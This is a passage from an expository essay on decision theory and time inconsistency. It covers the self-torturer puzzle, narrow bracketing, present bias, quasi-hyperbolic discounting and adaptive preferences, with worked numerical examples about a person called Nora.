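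The standard theorist can reasonably reply that the total risk can never exceed the sum of the individual risks. If each cigarette were worth its risk, and the pleasures added up, a lifetime of smoking would be worth its total risk too. A smoker who rejects a lifetime of smoking has therefore probably given too little weight to the risk of each cigarette, which seems too small to think about.

Voorhoeve and Binmore think the self-torturer whose steps hurt slightly is using the same shortcut as many of Tversky's participants. He treats the pain at neighbouring settings as the same and the money as different, so the pain counts only when he compares settings that are far apart. This shortcut saves effort and does little harm in most situations, but here it is disastrous.

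They suggest that he compare every setting with 0 instead. He asks how much money he would need, while at 0, to be indifferent between staying there and moving to the other setting. For example, he might need $60,000 to give up a move to setting 11, but pay up to $50,000 to avoid a move to setting 749. Setting 11 is then better than setting 749. He should consider the settings in an order that makes each one very different from the last, so that he cannot use the shortcut.

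Because this method gives each setting a number, it always produces a ranking, even if his answers are poor. Comparisons that all share one baseline contain no loops, so, like a chain of comparisons, they cannot expose an inconsistency. Voorhoeve and Binmore therefore have him check the result by using another baseline, such as 1000, and by comparing some distant settings directly. If the results disagree, he must decide which answers he trusts more. He needs a different baseline for settings close to 0 anyway, since he would be tempted to use the old shortcut there.

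### Is this only the paradox of the heap?

Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, yet removing enough grains does. Most philosophers conclude that one of the removals must make the difference. Some think there is a fact about which one it is, but that nobody can know it, while others think there is no such fact.

Elson (2016), in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, thinks the self-torturer has the same problem as the heap paradox (the "sorites" of the title). There must be some setting at which one more turn of the dial is worthwhile but the turn after that is not. In Elson's precise version of the case, each payment is worth 5 units and the pain grows by about a third at every setting. The man does best at setting 10, and by 16 he is worse off than he was at 0. Real preferences are vaguer, so the best setting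 becomes a range, and he should stop somewhere within it.

Tenenbaum and Raffman had already rejected the comparison with heaps. They said the self-torturer is deciding whether a particular increase in pain is worth $10,000, not looking for the last bearable pain. Elson replies that a heap paradox can arise for that decision too, because the point at which the pain starts to outweigh the money may be as vague as the point at which a heap stops being a heap.

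In *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy*, Asgeirsson defends the puzzle of the self-torturer against Elson by contrasting it with the sorites paradox. Partway through removing grains from a heap, the only reason left to call the pile a heap is that it was one a moment ago. The self-torturer, in contrast, has a new reason to take the money at every setting, whatever he did before. Elson denies this. On his figures, moving from setting 10 to 11 adds 5.8 units of pain for 5 units of money, however attractive the move looks. They disagree about how far to trust a person's judgement of one small step.

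Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, describes someone who starts at the best setting, knows it, and gets a single offer of $10,000 to go up one more notch. Accepting still seems reasonable, because the person gains a significant sum for an insignificant increase in pain. A defender of the standard theory has to call it a mistake, since by stipulation the person would end up worse off by their own values. I would side with the standard theory here, but only because the person in this case knows which setting is best, and no real person would.

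### Keeping the preferences and changing how he chooses

Quinn accepted that cyclic preferences like these can be rational. He thought the self-torturer should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, even if he would prefer to go further when he gets there. This departs from the standard theory, under which a person may always reconsider. The philosopher Michael Bratman defends keeping to the plan on the grounds that someone who abandons a decision to stop at 25 will probably abandon the next decision too, go all the way to the end and regret it.

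Tenenbaum and Raffman object that a reasonable person who goes past 25 can still stop at 26. He then has more money and a level of pain he finds acceptable, so it is hard to see what he did wrong. Budolfson has a more practical worry that the man knows least when he makes the plan. He cannot learn from trying a pain briefly what living with it would be like, or how it would compare with a fortune he has never had.

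Tenenbaum and Raffman's own solution starts from what they call vague projects, such as writing a book. No particular hour of work is necessary to finish the book, and on many afternoons the writer would rather read the newspaper. But a writer who gives in every time will never finish. The project therefore requires the writer to work often enough, and permits working at a given moment even when something else looks better. The self-torturer's project of living without much pain permits him to stop, while his project of making enough money rules out stopping too early. On this view, a pattern of choices can be irrational even though no single choice in it is.

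If they are right, a person should sometimes accept a step offered on its own, even if it would be reasonable to refuse the same step in a series. They imagine Barry, whose bad back already hurts as much as one of the middle settings on the dial. Researchers offer him $100,000 for a single injection that will make the pain imperceptibly worse. He should accept the offer, even though a self-torturer in equal pain may reasonably refuse to turn the dial any further.

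They also imagine an amnesiac self-torturer, who forgets each step after taking it and never expects another. Each of his choices seems reasonable, but he still ends up in agony. A person who answers a long list of separate questions is in much the same position. If the question on Nora's card is whether she would work one more evening this week, and the card has no information about the weeks before or after, she can only answer as the amnesiac would.

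In *The real puzzle of the self-torturer*, Andreou (2015) argues that philosophers misdescribe the puzzle when they say that rational choices lead the man to an outcome that serves his preferences worse than his starting point. As Budolfson explains Andreou's later book, *Choosing Well* (2023), someone with cyclic preferences will prefer another option whatever he chooses. But he can still sort the options into broad categories, such as "terrible" and "fantastic", that do not form a cycle. Rationality then requires him not to end up in a low category when a higher one is available. He should stop somewhere in the fantastic range, even though he would always prefer to go one notch further.

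He doesn't need to notice such small differences to sort settings into categories. In the invented example, every setting from 47 to 173 is within 1 unit of the best, so he might not be able to tell any of them from the best, but he could easily tell all of them from 1000.

Budolfson replies that the standard theory explains the categories just as well, as higher and lower parts of a single curve. He advises continuing until one can tell that one has passed the best point, and then stopping. In the example, a man who can notice a loss of 1 unit would stop at about 174, with roughly 9 of the 10 units he could have gained. But he would have to compare his situation with how things were dozens of settings ago, because if he compared it only with the previous week, he would never notice that he had gone too far.

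### Spectrum arguments

A person with perfect perception could still face a conflict between small steps and large ones. Larry Temkin, building on work by Stuart Rachels, constructed a series in which every difference is easy to notice. Asgeirsson sets out the three claims behind it:

- Any unpleasant experience is better than one that is only a little less intense but lasts twice as long.
- Unpleasant experiences form a continuous range, from torture down to the discomfort of a hangnail.
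- Mild discomfort throughout a life is better than two years of excruciating torture, however long the life is.

The series starts with the two years of torture, and each step makes the pain slightly milder and doubles its length. By the first claim, every step makes things worse. If "better than" is transitive, the two years of torture are better than the very long period of hangnail pain at the end, which contradicts the third claim.

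Temkin favours the explanation that different considerations matter in different comparisons. The doubled length decides the comparison between adjacent cases, while intensity decides the one between torture and a hangnail. He long leaned towards concluding that "better than" is not transitive, though he has since said that it is difficult to choose which claim to give up and that people are deeply divided over it. Quinn's position was less radical, because he allowed cycles in rational preference but not in what is actually better.

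The length of the series gives some reason to doubt the intuitions. If it takes 20 steps to get from torture to a hangnail, the hangnail lasts about two million years, and nobody has reliable intuitions about that. Still, anyone who builds a long-term ranking out of small comparisons could meet the same conflict over shorter periods. More sensitive questions would not remove it, so whoever builds the ranking would have to decide whether to believe the comparisons between neighbouring outcomes or the comparison between the first and the last.

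### Separate choices that combine badly

Two choices are enough to produce a bad combination. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 150 people to imagine facing two decisions at the same time, and to look at both before answering:

- Either A, a sure gain of $240, or B, a 25 percent chance to gain $1,000.
- Either C, a sure loss of $750, or D, a 75 percent chance to lose $1,000.

Most people preferred the sure gain (84 percent chose A) and gambled to avoid the sure loss (87 percent chose D). Altogether, 73 percent chose both A and D, while only 3 percent chose B and C. Adding up the outcomes gives:

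| Pair | 25 percent chance | 75 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| A and D | gain $240 | lose $760 |
| B and C | gain $250 | lose $750 |

B and C together are $10 better whatever happens. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the combined gambles to another 86 people, all of them chose the better pair.

Economists call this narrow bracketing, which means making each decision as if it were the only one. A test for cycles would not detect it, because preferring A to B and D to C is consistent. The problem appears only when someone adds the two choices together.

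The participants in 1981 were not playing for money. Matthew Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker repeated the experiment with real stakes in 2009, and 28 percent of their participants still chose the worse pair. Using all their data, they estimated that 89 percent of people bracket narrowly. They also proved that anyone who brackets narrowly will choose a worse pair from some set of gambles, unless their willingness to take a given gamble never changes with their wealth.

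*Narrow Bracketing in Effort Choices* gives a more general condition. Its proof establishes that bracketing makes no difference to a person's choices exactly when their preferences are additive, so that

$$U(X + Y) = U(X) + U(Y)$$

for all bundles $X$ and $Y$. This is a demanding condition for a life. Suppose that a practice room and a cello lesson are together worth 1 unit of money to Nora, but neither is worth anything without the other, and each costs 0.4. If someone offers her the room alone, she sensibly refuses, and she refuses the lesson alone for the same reason. She thereby misses a pair that is worth 1 and costs 0.8. A series of sensible refusals can keep a person away from a good outcome, just as a series of sensible acceptances can lead to a bad one.

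Ellis and Freeman (2020), in *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, tested whether people bracket narrowly, making each choice in isolation, or broadly, considering their choices together. Participants divided money between risky investments and between people, and shopped for bundles whose value the experimenters had set. Across these tasks, 40 to 43 percent of participants made choices that fitted narrow bracketing, and 0 to 16 percent made choices that fitted broad bracketing. The published version (2024) adjusted for some models fitting more patterns of choice by chance, and reported that narrow bracketing best described 74 percent of participants, broad bracketing 13 percent and something in between 6 percent.

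The shopping task is especially informative because the experimenters fixed what the bundles were worth, so unusual tastes could not explain why someone failed to combine purchases well. Someone trying to learn Nora's long-term goal from separate questions therefore cannot assume that she considered the others when answering each one, even if they are all on the same page.

The two-key experiment by Herrnstein and colleagues, in which pressing the quicker key made later waits longer, involves the same neglect spread over time. They call it melioration, which means choosing whatever currently pays at the higher rate and ignoring how the choice changes later rates. The earnings they reported would result if key 1 took 2 seconds, plus 0.4 seconds for every press of key 1 among the last ten, and key 2 always took 2 seconds longer than key 1. Someone who always pressed key 2 would then wait 4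 seconds each time, while someone who always pressed key 1 would wait 6.

With these waits, each press of key 1 saves 2 seconds immediately but adds 0.4 seconds to each of the next ten waits, or 4 seconds in all. The press adds twice as much time as it saves, but each delay is only a fifth as long as the immediate saving. If someone asked the participants before every press which key was quicker, they could answer correctly every time without mentioning those 4 seconds.

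Tversky and Kahneman's participants all chose well once they saw the combined gambles. Instructions only partly helped Herrnstein and colleagues' participants. They too might do better if they could choose between whole runs of presses, such as fifty presses of key 1 in about five minutes or fifty of key 2 in a little over three.

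## Does following each moment's preference carry out the long-term plan?

The people in the two-key experiment overlooked how each press affected their later waits. But someone who foresees every consequence can still abandon a good plan, because a cost or a pleasure may matter more to them once it is close. On Sunday, Nora plans to practise on Thursday evening. On Thursday she would rather see her friends, and on Friday she wishes she had practised. Her preference changed only because she gave Thursday a different weight when it arrived, since she had learned nothing new and her opinion of practice and of her friends was the same all week.

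### When will a person keep to the plan?

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked when a person who reconsiders a plan at every date will go on confirming it. Strotz's person has a fixed stock to use up over several years and knows exactly what the future holds. Consuming $c_t$ in year $t$ has a value $u(c_t)$, which the person multiplies by a weight $\lambda$ that depends on how far away the year is. Judged from year $s$, a plan is worth

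$$\sum_t \lambda(t-s)\,u(c_t).$$

Later judgements are guaranteed to agree with the original plan if and only if the weight changes by the same proportion with each extra year of delay, so that $\lambda(k) = \delta^k$ for some constant $\delta$. Economists call this exponential discounting.

In year 1, the person's weights on years 2 and 3 are $\lambda(1)$ and $\lambda(2)$, but when year 2 arrives they become $\lambda(0)$ and $\lambda(1)$. The person will divide the stock between the two years the same way both times only if the ratio of the weights is unchanged. For this to hold at every date, each weight must be the same fraction of the one before.

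Caring about particular calendar dates does not make a person's later preferences conflict with the plan. Strotz may want champagne more on his birthday, 26 September, than on other days, but he gives that date the same extra weight in March as in August. Conflict arises only when the weight depends on how far away the date is, because that delay shrinks as time passes.

Suppose an aunt leaves Nora £8,400 to spend on music over three years, and each doubling of a year's spending is worth the same amount to her. Her best plan is then to divide the money among the years in proportion to their weights.

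| Weights on this year, next year and the year after | Her plan in year 1 | What she spends |
|---|---|---|
| 1, ½, ¼ | £4,800, £2,400, £1,200 | £4,800, £2,400, £1,200 |
| 1, ½, ½ | £4,200, £2,100, £2,100 | £4,200, £2,800, £1,400 |

In the bottom row, she starts year 2 with £4,200, intending to spend half of it. But year 2 is now the present and has twice the weight of year 3, so she spends two-thirds.

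The weights in the top row make Nora less patient about year 3, yet she keeps to her plan exactly, so consistency is different from patience. Callender remarks in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting* that sticking to plans is the only virtue an exponential discounter is sure to have, since the plans may lead to ruin.

Strotz called a person who fails to notice this conflict a spendthrift. People who notice it can precommit by removing their later options or attaching a penalty to them. Otherwise they can plan consistently, which means rejecting every plan they know they won't follow and choosing the best of the rest. Consistent planning would not help Nora, because her best choice in year 1 would still be to spend £4,200. An account locked until year 3 would let her protect the equal split. Strotz himself took an academic salary in twelve monthly payments, although nine larger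 ones would have earned some interest. Strotz thought people would precommit more often if they were surer of their future tastes and opportunities.

### Why can foresight make things worse?

The most common model of such conflicts has just two parameters. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak devised it in 1968 to describe generations that care more about themselves than about any of their descendants, and David Laibson later applied it to a single person. It values a plan at date $t$ as

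$$U_t = u_t + \beta\left(\delta u_{t+1} + \delta^2 u_{t+2} + \delta^3 u_{t+3} + \dots\right).$$

Here $\delta$ is the ordinary exponential discount factor, and $\beta$ reduces the weight of everything that is not happening now. The person discounts exponentially when $\beta = 1$ and has a present bias when $\beta$ is below 1. Economists call the second case quasi-hyperbolic discounting.

Suppose $\beta = 0.5$ and $\delta = 1$, and Nora is choosing between a reward of 100 and a reward of 150 a day later. A week ahead, she halves both, to 50 and 75, so she prefers the 150. When the 100 is available immediately, she halves only the 150, to 75, so she prefers the 100.

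Her response depends on whether she foresees this. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) compares naive people, who expect their future choices to follow their present wishes, with sophisticated people, who predict their later choices correctly. In one example, a person has a coupon for one film on any of the next four Saturdays. The films get better each week, with values of 3, 5, 8 and 13. Again, $\beta = 0.5$ and $\delta = 1$.

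| Saturday | Film's value now | Naive person's value for waiting | Sophisticated person's value for waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 6.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 13 | | |

A person without present bias waits for the 13. The naive person intends to do the same, and so passes up the 3 and the 5, but gives in on the third Saturday and sees the 8. The sophisticated person foresees giving in on the third Saturday. Waiting on the second Saturday would therefore lead to the 8, which is worth only 4 from there, so the sophisticated person would take the 5. Waiting on the first Saturday would then lead to the 5, which is worth 2.5 from there, so the sophisticated person takes the 3.

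Expecting to give in at one step makes the step before it less worthwhile, so the whole plan unravels from the end. A binding promise would prevent this, though the naive person sees no need for one. On the first Saturday, the sophisticated person values a guaranteed 13 at 6.5, more than twice the value of the film on offer, so they would gladly give up the right to choose later.

Foresight helps with unpleasant tasks. O'Donoghue and Rabin reuse the four films, but now the person must miss one of them to write a report. Someone without present bias writes it on the first Saturday and misses the film worth 3. The naive person halves next week's loss, so it always looks smaller than this week's, and they put the report off until they have to miss the film worth 13. The sophisticated person puts the report off once but writes it on the second Saturday, knowing that they would otherwise keep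 delaying and miss the best film.

Naive people can suffer badly from even a slight bias, drifting from their plans although their tastes never change. Suppose a task takes 5 percent more effort every week, and $\beta$ is 0.9. Next week's effort always seems about 95 percent as great as today's (0.9 × 1.05), so a naive person puts the task off again. After fifty weeks, it takes more than eleven times as much effort as it did at the start.

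The coupon example also shows how choices can mislead someone trying to infer long-term goals. All three people rank the films identically in advance, yet they see films worth 13, 8 and 3. An observer might conclude that the person who sees the film worth 3 cares least about good films, even though that person understands the situation best.

### What must a small judgement include?

Following one-step preferences can carry out a long-term plan if each judgement includes the continuation value, which is the value of the situation a step leads to, including everything that can follow from it. Each Saturday, someone with a film coupon and no present bias only needs to judge whether tonight's film is worth more than keeping the coupon. On the last Saturday the coupon is worth 13. It is also worth 13 a week earlier, because the person would keep it rather than spend it on the film worth 8, and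 the same reasoning applies to each earlier Saturday. The person therefore passes up the films worth 3, 5 and 8 and sees the best one, without ever comparing whole plans.

The economist Tjalling Koopmans gave this idea a general form in 1960. In his recursive utility,

$$U_t = W(c_t, U_{t+1}),$$

where $c_t$ is what happens now, $U_{t+1}$ is the value of everything from the next period onwards, and a higher $U_{t+1}$ always makes $U_t$ higher. Take two plans that are the same today. Today's judgement can differ between them only through $U_{t+1}$, so it must rank them exactly as tomorrow's judgement will. The same holds between tomorrow and the day after, and so on along the chain. Exponential discounting is the special case $W = u(c_t) + \delta U_{t+1}$, but other forms work too, including some in which a person's patience depends on how good a future they expect.

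Following each moment's preference carries out the long-term plan only if the person's judgement at each moment includes the continuation value, which is the value of what comes after the current choice. Participants in the two-key experiment left it out when they compared the keys only by the next wait.

Successive selves must also agree on the continuation value, but they do not when $\beta = 0.5$. A person who still has the coupon on the third Saturday will get 8 from it. On the second Saturday, keeping the coupon is worth 4 to that person, or 6.5 if they can commit to waiting for the last film.

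The positive result helps Nora less than it seems to. A film schedule has a last date, and anyone can work backwards from it. But the continuation value of one more evening at the office includes the life it might lead to at forty, which Nora finds hard to judge. Her one-step answers would recover her long-term ranking only because she had already used that ranking to form them.

We can also question whether a thoughtful person's preferences should take Koopmans's form. In *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, Galperti and Strulovici (2013) give the example of winning a trip to Hawaii that is two weeks away. Next week you will already enjoy looking forward to it. If you care today about how well off you will be next week, you should count that enjoyment, but you may also care directly about how well off you will be during the trip. They prove that a person whose preferences keep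 the same form over time is consistent only if their well-being today depends only on present consumption and well-being in the next period. If such a person cares directly about well-being further ahead, they will disagree with their later self.

Present bias can come out of this kind of concern for the future. With $\beta = 0.5$ and $\delta = 1$, the formula above is mathematically the same as

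$$U_t = u_t + \tfrac{1}{2}U_{t+1} + \tfrac{1}{4}U_{t+2} + \tfrac{1}{8}U_{t+3} + \dots$$

A reward of 150 in two days makes $U_{t+2}$ equal to 150 and $U_{t+1}$ equal to 75. Half of 75 plus a quarter of 150 is 75, just as before. So the same person looks impulsive if we describe them by momentary pleasures and rather considerate if we describe them by their well-being on each future day. Both descriptions predict the same choices, so we can't tell from the choices which is right.

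### Did the person change, or did the date?

Strotz assumed that a person's attitude to a given delay stays the same from year to year. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates this assumption from two others with which researchers often confuse it. Suppose an experimenter asks Nora how much money she would need in order to wait an extra week, in three situations:

| | When she answers | The choice |
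|---|---|---|
| A | Today | $100 today, or more in a week |
| B | Today | $100 in four weeks, or more in five |
| C | Four weeks from now | $100 that day, or more a week later |

Her preferences are stationary if she gives the same amount in A and B, so pushing both payments back doesn't change her answer. They are time invariant if she gives the same amount in A and C, so her attitude to a week's wait doesn't depend on when we ask. They are time consistent if she gives the same amount in B and C, which concern the same payments on the same dates. Any two of these properties imply the third. For instance, if the amount in A equals both the amount in B and the amount in C, then the amounts in B and C are equal.

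In most experiments on impatience, participants have answered only questions A and B, in one sitting. A person who answers them differently has not reversed any preference, and may never do so. They will be inconsistent later if their attitude to waiting stays the same. But that attitude may change, for example because past choices have altered their tastes, and then their answers to A and B don't show whether they will be inconsistent.

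Halevy put all three questions to first-year economics students, who came to the same tutorial every week and so could collect later payments without an extra trip. They chose between $100 and amounts from $99 to $110 a week later. Of the 117 students in the main analysis, 56 (48 percent) were time consistent. In a second version with 59 students, 42 percent were.

A one-sitting test would have misclassified 40 of the 117 students. Twenty-five gave the same answer to A and B but changed their minds four weeks later, and 15 gave different answers to A and B but kept to them. Of the 61 inconsistent students, 37 had become less willing to wait and 24 more willing, a split that could easily be due to chance.

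Some of those who became less willing may have needed cash. Twenty-five students took every immediate payment in at least one list, and 18 of them were among the 37. Callender describes similar results from rural Nigeria, where 43 percent of people were inconsistent but only about half of these also violated stationarity. The rest tended to be short of money. If Nora's boiler breaks, she has a good reason to take £100 now instead of the £110 she had planned to wait for, and it would be unreasonable to hold her to the plan.

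### How strong is present bias?

Money is a poor test of present bias because a person can receive it on one day and spend it on another. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, therefore had people choose when to work. They recruited 102 people at Berkeley for seven weeks, with a $100 bonus at the end for completing everything. The tasks, such as transcribing a line of blurry Greek letters or clearing four rows in Tetris, were deliberately dull, and each took a little under a minute.

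In week 1, participants divided tasks between weeks 2 and 3 at several exchange rates between earlier and later work. In week 2 they made the same choices again without seeing their earlier answers, and they had to carry out one decision from either week. The 80 people in the main analysis had initially assigned an average of 26.6 tasks to week 2. In week 2 they cut this to 24.1, about 9 percent fewer, which saved roughly two minutes' work that week.

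The estimated $\beta$ was 0.89 for effort and 0.97 for money. People who showed more present bias about work did not show more about money, so it would be risky to measure a person's $\beta$ once and use it to correct everything they say.

Augenblick and colleagues later offered participants a way to make their earlier decisions more likely to count. When it was free, 59 percent took it, mainly those who had shown present bias about work. Hardly anyone would pay for it. Halevy questions the comparison, partly because participants made their early decisions about work in the laboratory and their later ones online.

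Cheung, Tymula and Wang also found present bias when they combined 86 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*. After correcting for selective reporting, they estimated $\beta$ at 0.94 for money (95 percent confidence interval 0.91 to 0.97) and 0.75 for other rewards (0.64 to 0.86). A $\beta$ of 0.75 means that a reward now is worth as much as one a third larger later. The bias was stronger for effort than for money, and stronger still for things people consume.

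In *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*, Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021) examined 220 estimates from 28 articles that used the same style of question as Augenblick and colleagues. They also found present bias on average, but the estimates varied greatly between studies, and the difference between money and other rewards shrank once they corrected for selective reporting. The effect for money is not always small. Cheung and colleagues found that Chinese students took 7 percent more money on the sooner date when that date was the present day, and 4.2 percent more food.

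Most of these experiments randomly select which of a person's answers will count, and that may hide some of the present bias. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, and found far greater present bias when the workers knew for certain that a decision would take effect. Nora's friends are certain to be at the pub on Thursday, so her bias may be closer to Reddinger's larger estimates.

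### Is it a mistake or a conflict?

If people reverse their plans because they miscalculated, someone building a long-term goal from their answers could correct the error. But if they reverse them because they want different things at different times, there is no error to correct, and somebody has to decide which preference should prevail.

Some apparent impatience comes from miscalculation. In *Complexity and Time*, Benjamin Enke, Thomas Graeber and Ryan Oprea asked people to value immediate payments that were repeatedly reduced by a fixed percentage. People's choices followed the same patterns that researchers usually attribute to impatience. Those who made larger errors also showed more of these patterns when payments were actually delayed.

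For example, taking 4 percent off £100 once leaves £96, and doing so twelve times in a row leaves about £61. Someone who finds this hard to work out might guess £85 and £70, which are too close together. If each reduction stood for a month's delay, these guesses would suggest that the person discounts the future by 15 percent a month over one month but only 3 percent a month over a year. The arithmetic errors alone would make them look present-biased.

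Confusion of this sort explains differences between short and long delays better than it explains what happened at Berkeley, where people faced the same choices twice and did less work when it was imminent. People there may instead have been too optimistic about how much they would feel like doing the following week. Gibson and co-authors tested this explanation in another experiment on effort by showing people information about their own past choices. The results ruled out present bias as the only cause of inconsistency and fitted optimism well. Optimism would also explain why so few people pay for commitments, since people who expect to behave well have no reason to buy one.

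I doubt that mistakes account for all of it. Strotz's person makes no mistakes, and neither does the sophisticated filmgoer, who predicts everything correctly and still chooses the worst film. Better information would not change what either of them wants at the moment of choice.

### Why trust the long view?

O'Donoghue and Rabin judge their examples from a "long-run perspective", meaning what a person would want for their future if no reward or cost were immediate. This perspective gives all four Saturdays equal weight and favours the best film. They admit the choice is debatable but think it better than requiring every self to agree, because one self could then block an option that nearly all the others much prefer. In the coupon example, the person would rather have the 13 than the 8 on every Saturday except the third.

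Philosophers have a more general argument, called temporal neutrality. As *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* explains, Henry Sidgwick and John Rawls both held that a rational person cares equally about all parts of life. The person may care less about later events because they are less certain, but not just because they are later. Taken strictly, this rules out any $\beta$ below 1. Economists add that a trader could exploit reversals by charging Nora a small fee to swap her 100 for the 150 a week in advance, then another fee to swap back when the 100 was at hand.

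Callender finds neither argument decisive and holds that discounting at a changing rate is often rational. The exploitation argument applies only to people who actually reverse their preferences, which a test done in one sitting cannot show. It is also weaker against sophisticated people, who would anticipate the second fee.

Strotz was uneasy about choosing between a person's earlier plan and their later preferences. He wrote that a person over time is "an infinity of individuals", and compared them to brothers who share an estate. The eldest living brother controls the money, and each year he dies and the next takes over. It isn't obvious that the first brother's plan should bind the rest. For practical purposes, though, Strotz would trust people to divide resources between future dates, as long as none of them was close. For example, Mr Smith in 1955 can judge fairly impartially between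 Mr Smith in 1960 and Mr Smith in 1970, because he is neither of them.

That seems to me a good rule when only the date has changed, but it is much weaker when the person has since learned something. On Sunday, Nora is impartial between Thursday and Friday, but she doesn't feel Thursday's tiredness and may be underestimating it. Galperti and Strulovici raise a different doubt. If present-biased people already take their well-being on every future day into account, their choices today may be a better guide to what is good for them than they appear from the long-run perspective.

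The psychiatrist George Ainslie describes how a person's long-term preferences can prevail without anyone imposing them. O'Donoghue and Rabin credit him especially with the idea that people's disagreements with themselves lead to a kind of bargaining. In Ainslie's account, a person treats today's choice as a precedent. If Nora skips practice this Thursday, she will expect to skip it on later Thursdays too, so she is in effect choosing between a long series of evenings with practice and a long series without it.

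Nora's choice between 100 now and 150 a day later can change if she expects to repeat it. With $\beta = 0.5$, the later reward is worth 75 to her today, so she takes the 100 if she considers only today's choice. If she expects to choose the same way next time, taking the early reward again adds 50 and waiting again adds 75, so the two options tie at 150. If today's choice predicts the next two as well, waiting wins by 225 to 200. Her bias is unchanged, but she is now comparing two series of rewards that lie mostly in the future.

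Ainslie's bargain works without a locked account, but only if Nora believes that one lapse will lead to others. A known end date weakens the bargain, because the final choice sets no precedent, and the plan can then unravel backwards as it did with the coupon. Exceptions weaken it too. If Nora can tell herself that this Thursday is special because a friend is visiting, she can skip practice without expecting to skip it on ordinary Thursdays. But if she allows herself no exceptions, she may go on practising every Thursday long after she has stopped wanting to be a musician, because even a sensible evening off would feel like the start of giving up.

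## What happens when each step changes the person who judges the next?

The way Nora spends her evenings also changes what she enjoys. By forty, her tastes may have changed so much that she would disagree with her twenty-five-year-old self about whether her life had improved. The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, compares this problem to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table. He argues that we can still use the rod if we know how its length changes.

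### How do tastes adapt?

If someone lives in the same situation for long enough, their tastes settle. Von Weizsäcker calls these settled tastes the preferences "induced" by that situation. In his simplest model, tastes settle in one period, so what Nora does this month determines what she likes next month.

Her preferences are adaptive if getting used to an option never turns her against it. More exactly, if she prefers B to A when she is used to A, she must still prefer B to A when she is used to B. Von Weizsäcker gives the example of someone in Berlin who would rather live in Paris and still prefers Paris after moving there. Fixed preferences also count as adaptive, because getting used to an option doesn't change them.

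People with adaptive preferences can be slow to move. Someone used to Berlin may prefer Berlin, but would prefer Paris if they were used to Paris. We then can't tell from either preference which city is better for them.

Von Weizsäcker addresses this by asking which situations a person can reach through an improvement sequence. In such a sequence, the person prefers each situation to the one before, judging by the tastes they have when they make the move. Nora might refuse to jump from A to C, but accept B, get used to it, and then accept C. If no improvement sequence leads from C back to A, we have some reason to call C better. If one does, we can't use improvement sequences to rank A and C.

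### When do improvements never lead back to the start?

Theorem 1 states that, under certain conditions, a person with adaptive preferences has no circular improvement sequences. Von Weizsäcker gives a short proof for a special case. Suppose we could measure Nora's enjoyment on one scale even as her tastes changed, and that she always enjoyed a situation most when she was used to it. Write $u(B \mid A)$ for how much she enjoys B when she is used to A. If she moves from A to B to C, and each move is an improvement, then

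$$u(A \mid A) < u(B \mid A) \le u(B \mid B) < u(C \mid B) \le u(C \mid C).$$

Her enjoyment rises when she moves, and it may rise again as she settles in. Because it only rises, she can never return to A, where it would have to be the same as it was at the start.

The general theorem does without this common scale, but it requires other conditions:

- The options are bundles of divisible goods, and a small enough change in the bundles or in the person's tastes never reverses a strict preference.
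- The person always prefers more of every good.
- If two sets of tastes differ, their indifference curves through the same bundle cross only at that bundle.
- With three or more goods, the person never needs a detour. If they can improve from $x$ to $y$ to $z$, then some mixture of $x$ and $z$ would also serve as the middle step.

The last condition lets von Weizsäcker reduce the problem to two dimensions. He replaces the detours in a sequence one by one until the whole sequence lies in a plane through its first and last bundles, then applies his proof for two goods.

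Theorem 2 runs the other way. Suppose that improvement sequences never circle and that the first two conditions above hold. Suppose also that, at constant prices and income, what the person buys always settles on the same bundle, whatever tastes they began with. Then there is a fixed ranking $V$ of all the bundles such that

$$V(y) > V(x) \text{ exactly when some improvement sequence leads from } x \text{ to } y.$$

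It also follows that the person's preferences are adaptive.

As a rough explanation, suppose someone's budget stays constant until their tastes settle. Each change they make within the budget is an improvement by their tastes at the time, so a series of improvements can lead from any other bundle they could have afforded to their final one. If improvements never form a cycle, their settled choices at different prices don't either, and economists had already proved that a utility function fits choices without cycles.

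Von Weizsäcker extends both theorems to tastes that change continuously. To extend Theorem 1, he also assumes that a person never comes to like an unchanging situation less while getting used to it.

### An example with two goods

Suppose Nora buys $x$ hours of cello lessons and $y$ hours out with friends each month. Let $w$ be the ratio of lessons to outings that she is used to, and $p$ the price of a lesson relative to an outing. In von Weizsäcker's example, she buys them in the ratio

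$$\frac{x}{y} = b\,w^{\mu}\,p^{-1/\gamma}.$$

Here $b$ is a constant, $\mu$ (between 0 and 1) is the strength of habit, and $1/\gamma$ measures how readily she substitutes one good for the other. With his values of $\gamma = 2$ and $\mu = \tfrac{1}{2}$, and with $b = 1$, the ratio is $\sqrt{w/p}$.

If Nora is used to equal amounts at equal prices and lessons fall to a quarter of their old price, she first raises the ratio from 1 to 2. As she gets used to each new ratio, she raises it again, to about 2.8, then 3.4 and 3.7, and eventually settles at 4, twice the ratio she would have chosen with fixed tastes.

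The same tastes determine which changes she will accept. If she is used to the bundle $(x, y)$, she prefers a new bundle $(x', y')$ exactly when

$$\frac{x}{x'} + \frac{y}{y'} < 2.$$

Suppose she starts with 4 hours of lessons and 16 hours with friends:

| She is used to | Offer | Sum | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 lessons, 16 friends | 13 lessons, 8 friends | 2.31 | refuses |
| 4 lessons, 16 friends | 6 lessons, 13 friends | 1.90 | accepts |
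| 6 lessons, 13 friends | 9 lessons, 10 friends | 1.97 | accepts |
| 9 lessons, 10 friends | 13 lessons, 8 friends | 1.94 | accepts |
| 13 lessons, 8 friends | 4 lessons, 16 friends | 3.75 | refuses |

The person refuses to make the whole change at once, but she accepts three steps that together produce the same change, and afterward she would not go back.

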